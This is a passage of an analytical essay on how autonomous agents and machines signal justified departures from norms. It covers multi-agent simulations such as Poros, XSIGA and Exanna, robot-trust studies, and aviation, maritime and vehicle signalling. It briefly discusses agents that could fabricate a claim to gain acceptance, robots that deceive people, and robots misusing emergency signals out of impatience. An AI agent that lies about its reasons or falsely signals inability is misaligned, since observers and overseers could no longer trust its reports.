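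An agent that lets the phone ring tells the neighbours who is calling and how urgent the call is. An agent that ignores a call can tell the caller where its owner is and who is nearby. Each recipient works out what it would have done in the same context, and sanctions the agent if it would have acted differently. Every agent also uses linear regression on its past interactions to predict which action will bring the best overall result. Over time, the norm "ignore calls in meetings" could therefore become "ignore calls in meetings unless they are urgent".

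The researchers ran societies of 250 or 1,000 agents for 3,000 steps and compared three kinds of agent. Fixed agents followed preset norms and chose at random when these conflicted. Sanctioning agents learned from being sanctioned but gave no reasons. Poros agents shared their context. In societies that weighed everyone's interests equally, observers regarded about 52% of the Fixed agents' actions as compliant, 61–64% of the Sanctioning agents' and 82–83% of the Poros agents'. A second measure, "social experience", adds up the payoffs of everyone affected by a call. It was about 0.55 for Fixed agents, 1.2 for Sanctioning agents and 2.2 for Poros agents. The size and density of the social network made little difference.

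The gain in social experience comes partly from the scoring. When a phone rings in a meeting, a neighbour in the Sanctioning society loses 1 point, while a Poros neighbour that would also have let it ring gains 1 point. The scoring therefore counts a disturbance as a benefit when the neighbour accepts the reason for it. But people at a meeting may well excuse a colleague and still lose their train of thought, just as B loses time in the aisle even if it believes A completely. The share of actions regarded as compliant is a better guide, though the comparison changes two things at once. Poros agents hear the context and also judge by what they have learned, whereas Sanctioning agents keep punishing according to the preset norms.

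Sharing everything also threatens privacy. Ajmeri and colleagues acknowledge this problem with their agents, which always reveal their context. They wanted to show the benefit of revealing it, and they left selective disclosure for later work.

### XSIGA shares the rule

*Socially Intelligent Genetic Agents for the Emergence of Explicit Norms* (Agrawal, Ajmeri and Singh, 2022) used the same phone calls but had agents share rules instead of facts. Its agent, XSIGA, has if–then rules such as "if the call is urgent, ring". Each rule has an expected reward and a fitness score, which measures how accurately the rule has predicted rewards. When a call comes in, the agent finds the rules that apply, adds up their expected rewards for each action, weighted by fitness, and takes the action with the highest total. A genetic algorithm creates new rules by recombining and altering the successful ones.

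The explanation consists of the rules that supported the chosen action. In the paper's example, Alice gets an urgent call from a relative during a meeting, and her agent lets the phone ring. Without an explanation, Bob's agent would see only a breach of "ignore calls during a meeting" and would sanction her. So Alice's agent sends two rules, "always ring an urgent call" and "always ring a call from family". Charlie's agent follows the urgency rule but not the family rule. It compares the urgency rule with "ignore calls during a meeting" and withholds the sanction if the urgency rule has the higher value. If it does sanction Alice, her agent lowers its estimate of the value of the rules it relied on.

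Agrawal and colleagues ran each simulation eight times for 10,000 steps. The comparison agents learned rules in the same way but didn't explain themselves. The next table shows these results alongside those for Poros in a small, dense network. In each cell, the left figure is for agents that learn but give no reasons, and the right figure is for agents that give reasons.

| Whose interests agents weigh | Poros: actions seen as compliant | Poros: social experience | XSIGA: actions seen as compliant | XSIGA: social experience |
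|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's equally | 61.2% → 82.0% | 1.11 → 2.14 | 55.6% → 88.8% | 1.21 → 1.94 |
| Mainly or only others' | 41.3% → 48.4% | −0.33 → −0.14 | 69.7% → 77.5% | 0.97 → 1.93 |
| Mainly or only their own | 63.5% → 82.0% | 1.22 → 2.13 | 49.2% → 68.5% | 1.10 → 1.55 |
| A mixture | – | – | 57.5% → 77.7% | 1.12 → 1.76 |

Giving reasons helped in every society, but it helped least among the considerate Poros agents. Those agents gave extra weight to their neighbours, so they ignored calls they should have answered. XSIGA's considerate agents did better, probably because they also took the caller's interests into account.

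Agrawal and colleagues point out that a neighbour in the selfish societies accepts an explanation whenever it would have done the same thing, even if that thing was selfish. Asking "would I have done that?" therefore measures how similar two agents are. It identifies justified exceptions only if the observer would break norms for good reasons alone. An impatient robot B, for example, would accept A's explanation that it was running late.

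XSIGA also shows how reasons can undermine a norm. In the society that weighed everyone's interests equally, agents that gave no explanations settled on cautious norms, such as ringing for urgent calls, for family or at home. When agents explained themselves, 91.2% of them adopted a single norm of always ringing, including for casual calls in libraries and meetings.

The payoffs explain why. Suppose a friend calls casually during a meeting with one neighbour present. If the phone rings and the neighbour would have let it ring too, the callee gets 0.5, the caller 0.5 and the neighbour 1, for a total of 2. If the phone stays silent and the neighbour prefers that, they get 0, −0.5 and 1, for a total of 0.5. So once agents accept each other's reasons for ringing, a noisy meeting scores four times as high as a quiet one. This is an improvement by Agrawal and colleagues' measure, but in the warehouse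 it would mean that robots could drive in any direction as long as they explained why, so the aisle would no longer be one-way. The mixed society ended up closer to what a warehouse needs, with agents letting their phones ring for urgent calls and for people they knew.

Sharing rules instead of whole contexts lets agents reveal less and decide faster. In a direct comparison of XSIGA, which shares rules, with Poros, which shares whole contexts, nearly the same percentage of actions looked compliant after 3,000 steps (73.8% and 74.3%). XSIGA withheld an average of 19.7% of the contextual facts, whereas Poros withheld none. XSIGA also decided about 50 times faster, because a Poros agent has to process a history that keeps growing.

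### Exanna and the mask

Even a rule can contain facts that don't concern the observer. *Value-Based Rationales Improve Social Experience* (Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh, 2024) presents a framework called Exanna, which removes some of these facts before the agent sends its rationale. Exanna chooses which facts to remove based on values, which are lasting motivations such as health or freedom.

Their example is set in an office during a pandemic. Bella isn't wearing a mask, partly because there is no infection risk and partly because masks give her eczema. Her colleague Alice is wearing one and notices. Both care about health. Bella's agent composes its rationale in four steps:

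1. It finds all its learned rules that apply to the situation.
2. It keeps the rules that recommend going without a mask and pools their conditions: there is no infection risk, Bella prefers not to wear a mask, and she is with a colleague.
3. It looks up which values matter to Bella and to Alice.
4. It deletes every private condition that relates to neither woman's values.

Bella's preference and her belief about the infection risk are both private. The rationale omits the preference because it relates to freedom, which keeps her eczema secret, but includes the belief because it relates to health. Alice receives the rationale that there is no risk and Bella is with a colleague.

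Alice's agent then changes its belief about the infection risk to "none". It looks for rules that apply under this belief and works out what it would do in Bella's place. If it would go without a mask, it accepts the rationale. Otherwise, it rejects the rationale and sanctions Bella. In the published pseudocode, a single applicable rule that favours going without a mask is enough for it to accept. Bella loses 0.5 points if a colleague rejects her rationale, 1 if a relative does and 0.25 if a stranger does.

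The example makes sense as described, but it would usually fail in the researchers' own simulation. Wearing a mask in an office earns 0.25 points there and not wearing one loses 0.25, whatever the risk. With no infection risk, the payoff for health is zero either way. So even if Alice fully believed Bella, she would still tend to put on a mask, and would reject the rationale. The norms that emerged are consistent with this. In each of the three societies that the researchers compared, more than 90% of agents adopted a rule to wear a mask in the office when there was no risk, they preferred not to wear one, and a health-minded colleague was watching.

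### Where Exanna's gains come from

The simulation has 200 agents who move between homes, offices, parties, a park and a hospital. Half care only about freedom and half only about health. Tzeng and colleagues tested three kinds of rationale, running the simulation ten times for each, with 30,000 steps per run. In the Share-All society, agents reveal everything, as in Poros. In the Share-Rules society, they reveal their decision rules, as in XSIGA.

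| Measure | Share-All | Share-Rules | Exanna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of rationales accepted | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Social experience (from −3 to 3) | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Share of private information kept | 0 | about 0 | 0.25 |
| Departure from the agent's own goals | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.12 |

Acceptance was two percentage points higher when agents told observers less, which weakly supports sending A's shorter message. Observers still rejected two rationales in five.

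The size of that gain relative to chance variation is also unclear. Tzeng and colleagues measure effect size by dividing the difference between two means by the standard deviation of the comparison society. Both the conference paper and its longer version give effect sizes of 1.80 and 3.11 for acceptance and the same pair for social experience, which is almost certainly a copying error. The rounded means and standard deviations suggest that the pair belongs to social experience and that the true values for acceptance are nearer 1 and 2.

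The longer version adds five runs with less extreme agents that give one value a weight of 0.7 and the other 0.3. Observers accepted 63% of Exanna's rationales, compared with 61% in Share-All and 60% in Share-Rules, but the lead over Share-All was not statistically significant. Social experience was 0.65, compared with 0.53 and 0.52, with effect sizes of 2.24 and 2.57. The improvement in social experience is therefore much better supported than the improvement in acceptance.

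Acceptance may have risen under Exanna because agents deviated from norms less often, rather than because they persuaded others better. Agents attach a rationale to everything they do, including wearing a mask, so conforming more can raise acceptance. Tzeng and colleagues report that Exanna agents at first received more negative sanctions than the others and then learned to depart from their own goals. The freedom-loving agents changed most, with their average departure rising from 0.06 to 0.09, and they gave up a little of their own payoff. One norm that emerged only under Exanna was to wear a mask with colleagues in the office despite preferring not to, with no condition about risk. When XSIGA agents shared their reasons, they largely abandoned the norm of silence, whereas Exanna agents that withheld some of theirs conformed more. An agent with good reason to break a norm needs something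 between these two outcomes, a norm that everyone normally follows and an exception that others accept when it comes up.

The privacy result follows almost directly from the set-up. A rationale can contain two private facts, the agent's belief about the risk and its preference about masks. When two agents with the same value meet, one of these facts is irrelevant to both, so the actor hides it and half of the private information stays secret. When agents with different values meet, each fact is relevant to one of them and the actor hides nothing. With equal numbers of agents holding each value, about half of all meetings are between agents with the same value, so the average share kept secret should be about 0.25, which is the reported figure. This score is not comparable with XSIGA's 0.197, which counts all contextual facts, not only the private ones in the rationale.

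By the same reasoning, the method protects privacy less as the audience grows. If A broadcasts to everyone nearby, and each private fact matters to somebody, A can't hide any of them. A would do better to send B the short message and put the details in a log that only the fleet manager can read. Exanna also treats all private facts as equally sensitive, so a customer's medical condition would count for no more than their taste in music. Tzeng and colleagues list the harm from lost privacy as a topic for future work.

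Exanna depends on agents knowing each other's type, and therefore each other's values. This is realistic in a warehouse where one company configures every robot, and much less so on a public road. To avoid this problem, A could cite in its message something nearly every observer cares about, such as not being near a fire.

None of the three simulations models lying. Alice's agent accepts Bella's claim about the risk without checking it, so Bella could gain the same acceptance by making the claim up. In *Norm Enforcement with a Soft Touch*, a related simulation of how observers respond to norm violations, Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh (2024) explicitly assume that all communication is "genuine and honest". Ajmeri and colleagues mention white lies as a topic for later study, with the example of a man who says his son is in hospital when the son is in drug rehabilitation. Leaving out a private fact,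 as Bella does with her eczema, is a safer way for an agent to protect privacy than lying.

### Explanation or justification

In these simulations, software agents are judged by other software agents. But people also work in A's warehouse, and they may react to the wording of A's reason as well as to the facts in it.

In *The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement*, Malle and Phillips distinguish explanations from justifications. An explanation gives an agent's reason for acting, and a justification also names the norms or values the action upheld. "I turned round because a battery in my load is overheating" is an explanation. It becomes a justification if A adds that keeping fire away from people matters more than following the arrows.

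Malle and Phillips ran three experiments, with 3,596 participants in total, about robots that can keep one norm only by breaking another. Justifications reduced moral disapproval and restored the robot's perceived trustworthiness more than explanations alone did, even when participants disagreed with the robot's choice. The researchers conclude that people blame the robot for the particular violation while crediting it with the ability to make trustworthy decisions.

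That combination would be useful to A. A worker who had to jump aside might still think A should have parked, yet be willing to work near it the next day. The simulated observers can't react this way because they can only accept or reject a rationale.

A justification needs a norm that outranks the broken one, and some deviations have no such norm. *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, a 2024 study of robots that deceive people, asked participants to justify the robots' behaviour. Participants offered the fewest justifications for a robot that concealed one of its own capabilities. When a robot lied about the outside world, they could easily imagine a kind motive, such as sparing somebody's feelings.

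There is also evidence that wording hardly matters. In *Framing Effects on Judgments of Social Robots' (Im)Moral Behaviors* (2021), a robot explained morally ambiguous behaviour as good for itself, good for others, morally good, logical or normal. When participants watched the robot on video, the explanation it gave made no significant difference to their moral judgements or trust. When the robot was in the room, the effects were still small, although people held it less responsible for behaviour that touched on liberty or oppression if it called the behaviour normal. This weakens the case for careful phrasing, but it doesn't contradict Malle and Phillips, who more directly tested naming the norm that an action upheld, which is more specific than calling the action normal or good.

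Being specific seems to help as well. *REX* (2024), a study of household-style conflicts between a robot's action and its user's wishes, compared explanations that named only the type of conflict with explanations that gave the reasoning behind the conflict and the robot's response. Participants rated their trust and satisfaction significantly higher when they got the reasoning. Their comments suggest that the detail let them see the robot's action as deliberate and not as a malfunction. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* cites a similar finding that detailed explanations restored more trust than generic acknowledgements after a robot had failed. "Fire risk" is therefore a better reason than "emergency", and "battery overheating" is better still if there is time for it.

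What the robot blames also matters. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes an experiment by Bai and Chen in which a robot departed from a person's directions during a navigation task. Blaming outside circumstances repaired trust best, and blaming a lapse in the robot's own integrity repaired it least. A can truthfully blame the battery, but a merely impatient robot would also blame an outside cause, so observers can't take such an explanation as a sign of honesty.

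Robot B can use a justification even though it has no feelings of disapproval to soothe. If the fleet has agreed that fire safety outranks aisle direction, B can learn from the justification which two norms to compare, and then has to check only whether the battery is overheating. XSIGA's explanations are close to this kind of justification because they name the rules that supported the action, but each XSIGA agent learns its own ranking of the rules. A shared ranking would also make it harder for an explanation alone to become sufficient grounds for driving the wrong way.

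A can therefore send B a short code for the broken norm, the norm that outranks it, and the temperature reading. People in the aisle need ordinary words, so A could tell them something like "Battery overheating. I'm going against the arrows to get it away from people. Please stand clear."

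## Choosing the channel and the moment

A now has a code for B and a spoken warning for the people in the aisle, but it still has to choose which channels to use, whom to address, and whether to start moving before or after it sends the warning. Suppose both robots travel at 1.5 metres per second and are 30 metres apart when A turns round, so they would meet after ten seconds. A's spoken warning, from "Battery overheating" to "Please stand clear", has 16 words and takes about six and a half seconds at an ordinary speaking pace. If both robots kept moving while A spoke, the distance between them would shrink by about 19 metres. A radio code would reach B almost at once, but a worker wouldn't understand it.

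Pilots, ships' crews and drivers face the same trade-offs. The evidence about their signals comes mostly from rulebooks and incident reports, not experiments, so it is much more useful for identifying ways a signal can fail than for estimating how often signals fail.

### Emergency Autoland: announce, pause, then turn

Garmin's Emergency Autoland, which lands a light aircraft when the pilot seems unable to fly, is the closest existing parallel to A because the machine both deviates and announces the deviation. According to the FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview*, the aircraft does not change its route when controllers tell it to, does not detect or avoid other traffic, may land in the opposite direction to other aircraft, and stays on the runway afterwards. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's safety notice *Garmin Emergency Autoland* (2024) adds that it can't give way and won't break off a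 landing if something is blocking the runway. Everyone else therefore has to keep clear of it and needs early warning to do so.

A pilot or passenger can start the system with a button. It also starts by itself if it senses erratic flying, or after an automatic emergency descent, when the pilot doesn't respond to its checks. It then works through a fixed sequence:

1. It allows a short delay in which someone can cancel an accidental activation. The delay is up to 10 seconds after a button press and 2 minutes after an automatic start.
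2. It sets the aircraft's transponder, the device that answers radar, to code 7700, which means a general emergency.
3. It transmits a Mayday call on the last frequency the pilot selected and on 121.5 MHz, the emergency frequency that pilots call "guard". The call identifies the aircraft, says that Autoland is active and asks listeners to stand by.
4. It flies straight and level for 25 seconds, unless terrain or an obstacle is close.
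5. It transmits a second message with the words "pilot incapacitation", the aircraft's position, the destination airport, the runway and the number of minutes to landing. Then it starts turning towards the airport.
6. It repeats and updates the message during the flight, and announces any change of destination immediately.
7. After landing, it announces that a disabled aircraft is on the runway, every 90 seconds on the airport's own frequency and every 5 minutes on guard.

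The FAA says the 25 seconds give controllers time to move conflicting traffic. At 250 knots an aircraft covers about 3.2 kilometres in that time, but it flies straight and level, as everyone around it already expects. So Autoland delays the deviation without delaying the alarm. It also splits the message, so a controller can begin clearing traffic after step 3, before knowing where the aircraft will go.

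Each channel reaches people whom the others might miss. The transponder code shows up on radar screens. The last selected frequency normally reaches the controller responsible for the aircraft and the pilots that controller is talking to. The guard frequency reaches anyone else monitoring it, such as a pilot working with a different controller. None of these channels is strictly private, which helps in an emergency because a warning can reach people nearby even if the sender doesn't know who they are.

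The system also depended on controllers responding appropriately to a synthetic voice. The FAA's *Emergency Autoland System* (2020), a notice to controllers, counted "a system-generated transmission from an aircraft" as declaring an emergency, like a declaration by the pilot. It warned controllers that their calls to the aircraft might go unanswered and told them to work with whatever information they had. Without such a rule, a careful controller might reasonably spend the 25 seconds trying to get a human to confirm the message.

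### A wrong reason and a correct forecast

Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025. Thurber reports in *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation* that a Beechcraft King Air flying from Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers, rapidly lost cabin pressure as it climbed through 23,000 feet. The pilots put on their oxygen masks, and the emergency descent and Autoland systems engaged automatically. Autoland chose Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver. It announced "pilot incapacitation", gave the aircraft's position as two miles south of the airport, and announced a landing in 19 minutes on runway 30 Right.

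Neither pilot was incapacitated. The operator, Buffalo River Aviation, said the pilots had deliberately left the system engaged because they were in cloud over mountains, ice was forming, and they did not know why the pressure had failed. They were ready to take over if it malfunctioned. The company's chief executive, Chris Townsley, said reports of incapacitation were incorrect and came solely from the automated messages, in a statement that also appears in King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation*.

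The forecast in the same message was accurate on the points that mattered. The aircraft flew a wide circle, lined up with runway 30 Right and landed. Meanwhile, the tower controller told another pilot to make a full-stop landing, cleared the King Air to land on any runway in case its crew could hear, and closed the airport to other arrivals, expecting the aircraft to stop on the runway. The controller could do this without knowing whether the pilots were unconscious, because the destination, runway and time were enough to keep other aircraft out of the way.

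The reason matters more to rescuers and reviewers. In its notice, the UK CAA tells air traffic staff and airports to assume a medical emergency on board whenever Autoland is active. Rescuers who followed that advice in Colorado would have prepared for an unconscious pilot, but the aircraft had an unexplained pressure failure and two people on board were breathing oxygen. A reviewer deciding afterwards whether the crew acted properly also needs the true reason. The FAA announced an investigation, and its first statement, quoted in AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes*, described the event as a pilot losing communication with air traffic control.

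The mistake arose because the message reported an inference. The system had detected that the cabin had lost pressure, and it had not received the pilot input that would have stopped the system. "Incapacitation" is a sensible guess from those two facts, and the safest one after a pressure failure at 23,000 feet. But a message such as "cabin pressure lost, no pilot input" would have been just as short, and true whether the pilots were unconscious or had chosen not to intervene. This is another reason for A to report its temperature reading and not a fire.

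The stated reason proved difficult to correct. Ryan Barstad, a pilot who had just taken off from the same airport, heard the automated voice on guard a couple of times, then someone who seemed to be speaking through an oxygen mask say that they had lost pressurisation. That person stopped transmitting after a couple of calls. Meanwhile, on the tower frequency, the controller described the King Air as "nordo", meaning without a working radio, and the automated voice kept repeating "pilot incapacitation". According to the UK CAA, anyone on board can transmit on guard by pressing the talk button, and this suspends the automated messages until at least 30 seconds after the button is released. But none of the system's five stored messages withdraws the emergency or changes the reason for it.

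This is a single flight, and the account of what happened in the cockpit comes from the company that operated it. Still, the broadcast doesn't match that account, whether the pilots had a good reason that the broadcast misstated or a poor one that it replaced with a better one.

### Reporting a collision-avoidance manoeuvre

A crew has much less than twenty-five seconds when another aircraft is on a collision course. Many aircraft carry a system called TCAS, which tracks nearby transponders and, at the last moment, tells the pilots to climb or descend. This instruction is called a resolution advisory, or RA. If both aircraft have TCAS, the two systems coordinate their advisories so that one aircraft climbs while the other descends.

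An RA often contradicts the crew's clearance from air traffic control. Following clearances is one of the strictest norms in aviation, but the rules themselves require pilots to follow the RA even against a controller's instruction. ICAO, the United Nations agency that sets international aviation standards, also requires them to change the flight path no more than needed to follow the RA, return promptly to the clearance, and tell the controller that they are doing so.

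Pilots responding to a TCAS advisory act before they signal. The FAA's *TTP Industry Alert Bulletin* (2022) tells them to contact the controller as soon as practicable after responding. When TCAS strengthens or reverses an advisory, the aircraft is expected to begin responding within two and a half seconds, and a pilot who explained first could use up all of that time.

To keep the report short, the rules fix its wording. EUROCONTROL's *When ATC meets TCAS II* (2007), a bulletin from the European air traffic organisation, describes the phrases that came into force that year, and the UK CAA's *Appendix 1 to AMC1 SERA.14001 General* still lists the main ones:

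- "TCAS RA" means that the crew is leaving its clearance to follow an advisory.
- "Unable, TCAS RA" means that the crew can't obey an instruction it has just received, because the instruction contradicts the advisory.
- "Clear of conflict, returning to", followed by the clearance, means that the danger is over and the aircraft is on its way back.
- "Clear of conflict", followed by the clearance and "resumed", means that it is already back.

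The phrase "TCAS RA" works because the rules attach consequences to it, although it doesn't mention whether the aircraft is climbing or descending. The controller must stop trying to change the aircraft's path, and is no longer responsible for keeping it apart from other aircraft that the manoeuvre directly affects. The controller becomes responsible again only after acknowledging a report that the aircraft has resumed its clearance, or after acknowledging a report that it is returning to its clearance and giving a new one that the crew accepts. Both sides therefore know when the exception has ended.

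The bulletin describes incidents with and without a proper report. In one, a controller using out-of-date altitude data told a Boeing 737 to climb and an Airbus A320 to descend when the A320 was already above. Their TCAS units issued advisories to do the opposite. Both crews followed the advisories and reported them, the controller acknowledged and gave no more instructions, and the aircraft passed 1,080 feet apart vertically.

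In another, a Boeing 777 mistakenly climbed above its cleared level towards an Airbus A319. TCAS commanded the 777 to climb and the A319 to descend. The 777's pilot radioed, "We have a traffic alert." This could describe a lesser TCAS warning that requires no manoeuvre. The controller, unaware of the RA, told the 777 to descend immediately, and its pilot obeyed. With both aircraft descending, they passed through the same height 1.6 nautical miles apart.

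Poor wording was only one cause, since the 777's pilot should have followed the advisory whatever the controller said. The bulletin is training material, and EUROCONTROL selected its examples to make a point. But it documents several other vague reports, such as "We had a TCAS" and "We have it on TCAS", which suggests that people under stress readily replace a fixed phrase with one that sounds similar. Software agents have an advantage because they can send the right code every time, but an agent built on a language model may lose it if it writes each warning from scratch.

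In a third incident, two crews received advisories, followed them only in part, and reported none of them. The controller saw one of the aircraft, an A320, leave its assigned level and reminded its pilot of the clearance. The pilot then explained the RA and said the aircraft was already climbing back. Until then, the controller could not tell a crew avoiding a collision from one ignoring its clearance, which is B's problem in the aisle. The reminder did no harm because it came late and was mild, but an order to climb during the A320's TCAS advisory to descend could have been dangerous.

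The last incident is the reverse, and shows that a correct phrase doesn't help when the sender's behaviour doesn't match it. After levelling off at the wrong height, the crew of a regional jet reported a resolution advisory in the past tense, then spent almost 30 seconds discussing with the controller which height they had been cleared to. They never changed their flight path in response to the advisory, although another aircraft was at the same height, 1.6 nautical miles away.

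### Codes that refer to an agreed plan

A drone that has lost its control link has no pilot on board to explain a manoeuvre afterwards, and its remote pilot can no longer steer it. It can still transmit a transponder code. Nearly all of the 4,096 possible codes serve only to tell aircraft apart, but a few have fixed meanings: 7700 is a general emergency, 7600 a radio failure, and 7500 a hijacking or other unlawful interference.

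Transponder code 7400 means that a drone has lost its control link. Flightradar24's *Squawk 7400* explains why the older codes would mislead. Code 7700 suggests that lives may be at risk, which is usually untrue of a drone that is following its program. Code 7600 suggests that a pilot is still in control and has only lost radio contact.

The code says nothing about where the drone is going, so it depends on a plan that controllers already have. In the United States, the FAA's *Section 2. Beacon/ADS-B Systems* gives the steps for a controller who sees it:

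1. Look up the lost-link procedure in the drone's certificate or authorisation.
2. Coordinate with others as needed so that the drone can carry out the procedure.
3. Tell the supervisor, when feasible, so that there is a record.
4. If the drone departs from the procedure, handle the situation as a possible emergency.

The UK CAA's *Addition of SSR A7400 as a Special Purpose Code* (2026), which took effect on 7 May 2026, works similarly but handles a mismatch differently. The controller treats a drone showing 7400 as an unknown aircraft if it departs from its briefed path or if the controller has no details of the operation. When the link comes back, the remote pilot arranges the next steps directly with the controllers.

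So a four-digit code can stand for a message of any detail, provided the observer received the details beforehand. The UK instruction notes that a drone's lost-link path may be complex and unique to one operation, and no controller could absorb such a path from a live broadcast. Having the path in advance also lets the observer compare it with what the drone does. A stored route from every aisle to the fireproof container would allow the same comparison for B.

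Such a plan covers only emergencies that somebody foresaw, and new codes take a long time to gain universal recognition. Flightradar24 dates the American use of 7400 to 2016, but the ICAO amendment that made it an international standard applies only from 26 November 2026 (Civil Aviation Authority of Fiji, *Adoption of Amendment 92 to Annex 10, Vol IV*, 2026). Transponders must keep raising an alert while they show 7400 only if their model is certified from 2030 onwards.

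Franklin (2025), in *Changes to SERA*, describes a rule that the European Union introduced in May 2025 for crews that lose their radio. Under the older system, they set transponder code 7600 whatever they intended to do next. Now, a crew flying on instruments that loses its radio, finds itself in clear weather and decides to land at the nearest suitable airport sets 7601. If it stays on its filed route, it still sets 7600. Both codes signal that the radio has failed, but they let the controller predict different actions. With 7600, the controller has to keep the filed route clear, whereas 7601 indicates that the aircraft has left that route and will land soon.

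The United Kingdom and Switzerland have not adopted 7601, according to Flightradar24's *Squawk 7601*. Some airline pilots consulted for the article found the distinction useful, while others thought 7600 was enough. In a notice to pilots, the UK CAA (2025) lists the code as one of three main differences between British and EU radio-failure procedures. Another is how long an aircraft should hold its last assigned speed and level (20 minutes under the EU rules). A crew crossing the border with a dead radio therefore has to remember which rules apply. The extra code helps people who have learned it predict what the aircraft will do, but it may confuse others. A warehouse fleet should therefore probably add a code only when observers would act differently on receiving it.

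### The ship that can't keep out of the way

Ships have a signal that reveals less about the cause than any of these codes. NOAA's *Navigation Rules* (2026), an official American edition of the international and inland collision rules, defines a vessel "not under command" as one that "through some exceptional circumstance" can't manoeuvre as the rules require and so can't keep out of another vessel's way. At night it shows two red lights, one above the other, visible from all directions. During the day it shows two balls or similar shapes. Nautical Know How's *Rule 27* adds that a ship moving through the water also shows its sidelights and stern light, from which others can roughly tell its heading.

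The lights signal to the crew of an approaching ship that the usual rules about who gives way no longer apply. They don't show whether an engine has failed or a rudder has jammed, but the crew doesn't need that information. The signal works wherever the lights are visible, requires no radio or common language, and lasts as long as the problem does.

The rules do give a separate signal for one broad kind of cause, the vessel's work. A vessel "restricted in her ability to manoeuvre" can't keep clear because of work such as laying a cable or launching aircraft, and it shows red, white and red lights. Other vessels need to go round it, just as they go round a vessel with an exceptional problem. Extra lights give more guidance where others need it. A dredger shows two red lights on the side with an obstruction and two green ones on the side where others may pass, and three green lights on a minesweeper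 mean that it is dangerous to come within 1,000 metres, as a guide to *Rule 27* explains.

A could use the same display as a ship that is not under command, but it would need a different meaning, because the ship is unable to comply and A has chosen not to. If A signalled inability, B might expect it to drift or stop, and would be surprised when it drove purposefully towards the entrance. The signal would also be false. Robots that were merely in a hurry would have an incentive to misuse it, because a signal of inability doesn't ask others to judge the actor's choices.

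Ships signal deliberate manoeuvres in advance. Under the international rules, a ship that wants to overtake another in a narrow channel first sounds a signal stating its intention if the ship ahead would have to move aside to let it pass safely. If the ship ahead agrees, it sounds a reply and makes room. If it is in doubt, it can sound a different signal. This takes longer than a broadcast, but neither ship has to guess whether the other has understood. This kind of exchange suits cases where the actor needs the observer's help, as A does if B has to back out.

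The manoeuvre itself can also be a signal. Under the same rules, a ship that turns or slows down to avoid a collision should make the change large enough to be "readily apparent" to another vessel, and avoid a succession of small changes. If a ship turns a few degrees at a time, others may be unsure whether it has changed course. A should likewise turn round completely and then drive at a steady speed. If it reversed in short bursts, B could think it had a navigation fault.

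### Hazard lights

Cars have no equivalent of the two red lights. Their hazard lights are clearer than a horn but still cover several situations. Britain's Highway Code lets a stationary vehicle use them to warn that it is temporarily obstructing traffic. A moving vehicle may use them only on a motorway or similarly fast road, to warn drivers behind of a hazard ahead. California's Vehicle Code permits them on a vehicle that is disabled, or that is approaching or passing an accident or hazard.

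A car's flashing hazard lights can mean that the car is an obstacle or that there is an obstacle ahead of it. A driver behind should look for a way round in the first case, but that may be the worst thing to do in the second. Drivers also use hazard lights when they double-park, although the Highway Code warns against treating the lights as an excuse. In most cars, the hazard lights flash both indicators at once. Switching them on warns others that something is unusual, but it also prevents the driver from signalling a turn, which is the main way to show what the car will do next.

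The lights also have no separate end signal. When they stop flashing, the car may be about to move, or the driver may have decided that it is now properly parked.

### Waymo cars in the San Francisco blackout

The consequences were visible in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, the day of the King Air flight. A fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses, and traffic lights went dark. Fortune (2025) describes videos in which some driverless Waymo taxis stopped abruptly before a junction with their hazard lights blinking, while others stopped in the middle of it and other cars had to swerve round them. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) also reports cars standing in the street with hazard lights flashing.

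Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives the company's account of the blackout. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes request a confirmation check before proceeding. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but the blackout caused so many requests at once that a backlog formed. Some cars waited too long for an answer and added to the congestion. As the outage went on, Waymo suspended the service, directed its cars to pull over and park, and returned them to their depots in waves.

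Waymo described the confirmation checks as a precaution from its early deployment that had worked during smaller outages. It said it was giving the cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively, and revising its emergency procedures. The figure of 7,000 crossings suggests that the cars could usually handle a dark signal, but Waymo didn't publish how many got stuck, so the failure rate can't be calculated.

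Other drivers could see a stationary car with flashing lights, but they couldn't tell whether its computer had failed or whether it was waiting for a reply, letting a passenger out, or about to take its turn at the junction. The difference mattered because driving round a broken-down car makes sense, but driving round one that is about to move could cause a collision. They also couldn't tell whether the delay would last five seconds or half an hour. If a car was waiting for a reply, that was the most useful fact to share, and its systems had it, but the hazard lights couldn't convey it.

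These stops were failures, not justified exceptions. The company wanted the cars to cross, and nobody who knew the reason for the delay would have thought blocking the junction was a sensible response. The ships' distinction between inability and choice would have helped here. If a car had shown the equivalent of "not under command", the drivers behind it would at least have known not to wait.

A better signal would have reduced the guessing and swerving, but the cars would still have been in the way. Waymo's remedy was to make the cars need fewer answers, which seems right. The blackout also shows a limit of the advice that an agent should ask permission whenever somebody can answer in time. One robot with a leaking battery can expect a quick reply from the fleet manager. But if a power failure affects two hundred robots, they may all ask in the same minute, and a channel that can handle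 one emergency will fail. Each robot needs a default for when no answer arrives. Stopping is often a good one, but a robot in a junction should get out of it first.

### Announcing that a car will cross the stop line

Radio could in principle do better than flashing lights. Engineers have defined messages that cars send directly to each other and to roadside equipment. The main American dictionary for these messages is SAE International's *J2735* (2024). One of them, the basic safety message, normally goes out about ten times a second with the car's position, speed and heading. It can also carry event flags, each a single bit that is on or off. One flag means the car expects to cross a stop line without stopping.

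The standard therefore lets a car announce this deviation before it happens. Reference documents for connected vehicles define similar warnings. Iteris' *vehicle_intersection_infringement* describes data for a vehicle that "is about to infringe upon an intersection" by not stopping at the stop bar or for a red light. The data include the vehicle's recent path, the time and the lane. A related entry from FDOT, Florida's transport department, covers a vehicle already making a forbidden movement, such as running a red light, and includes information about other road users in its path. MARC's *ITS Standards Support for intersection infringement info* lists J2735 among the standards behind that entry.

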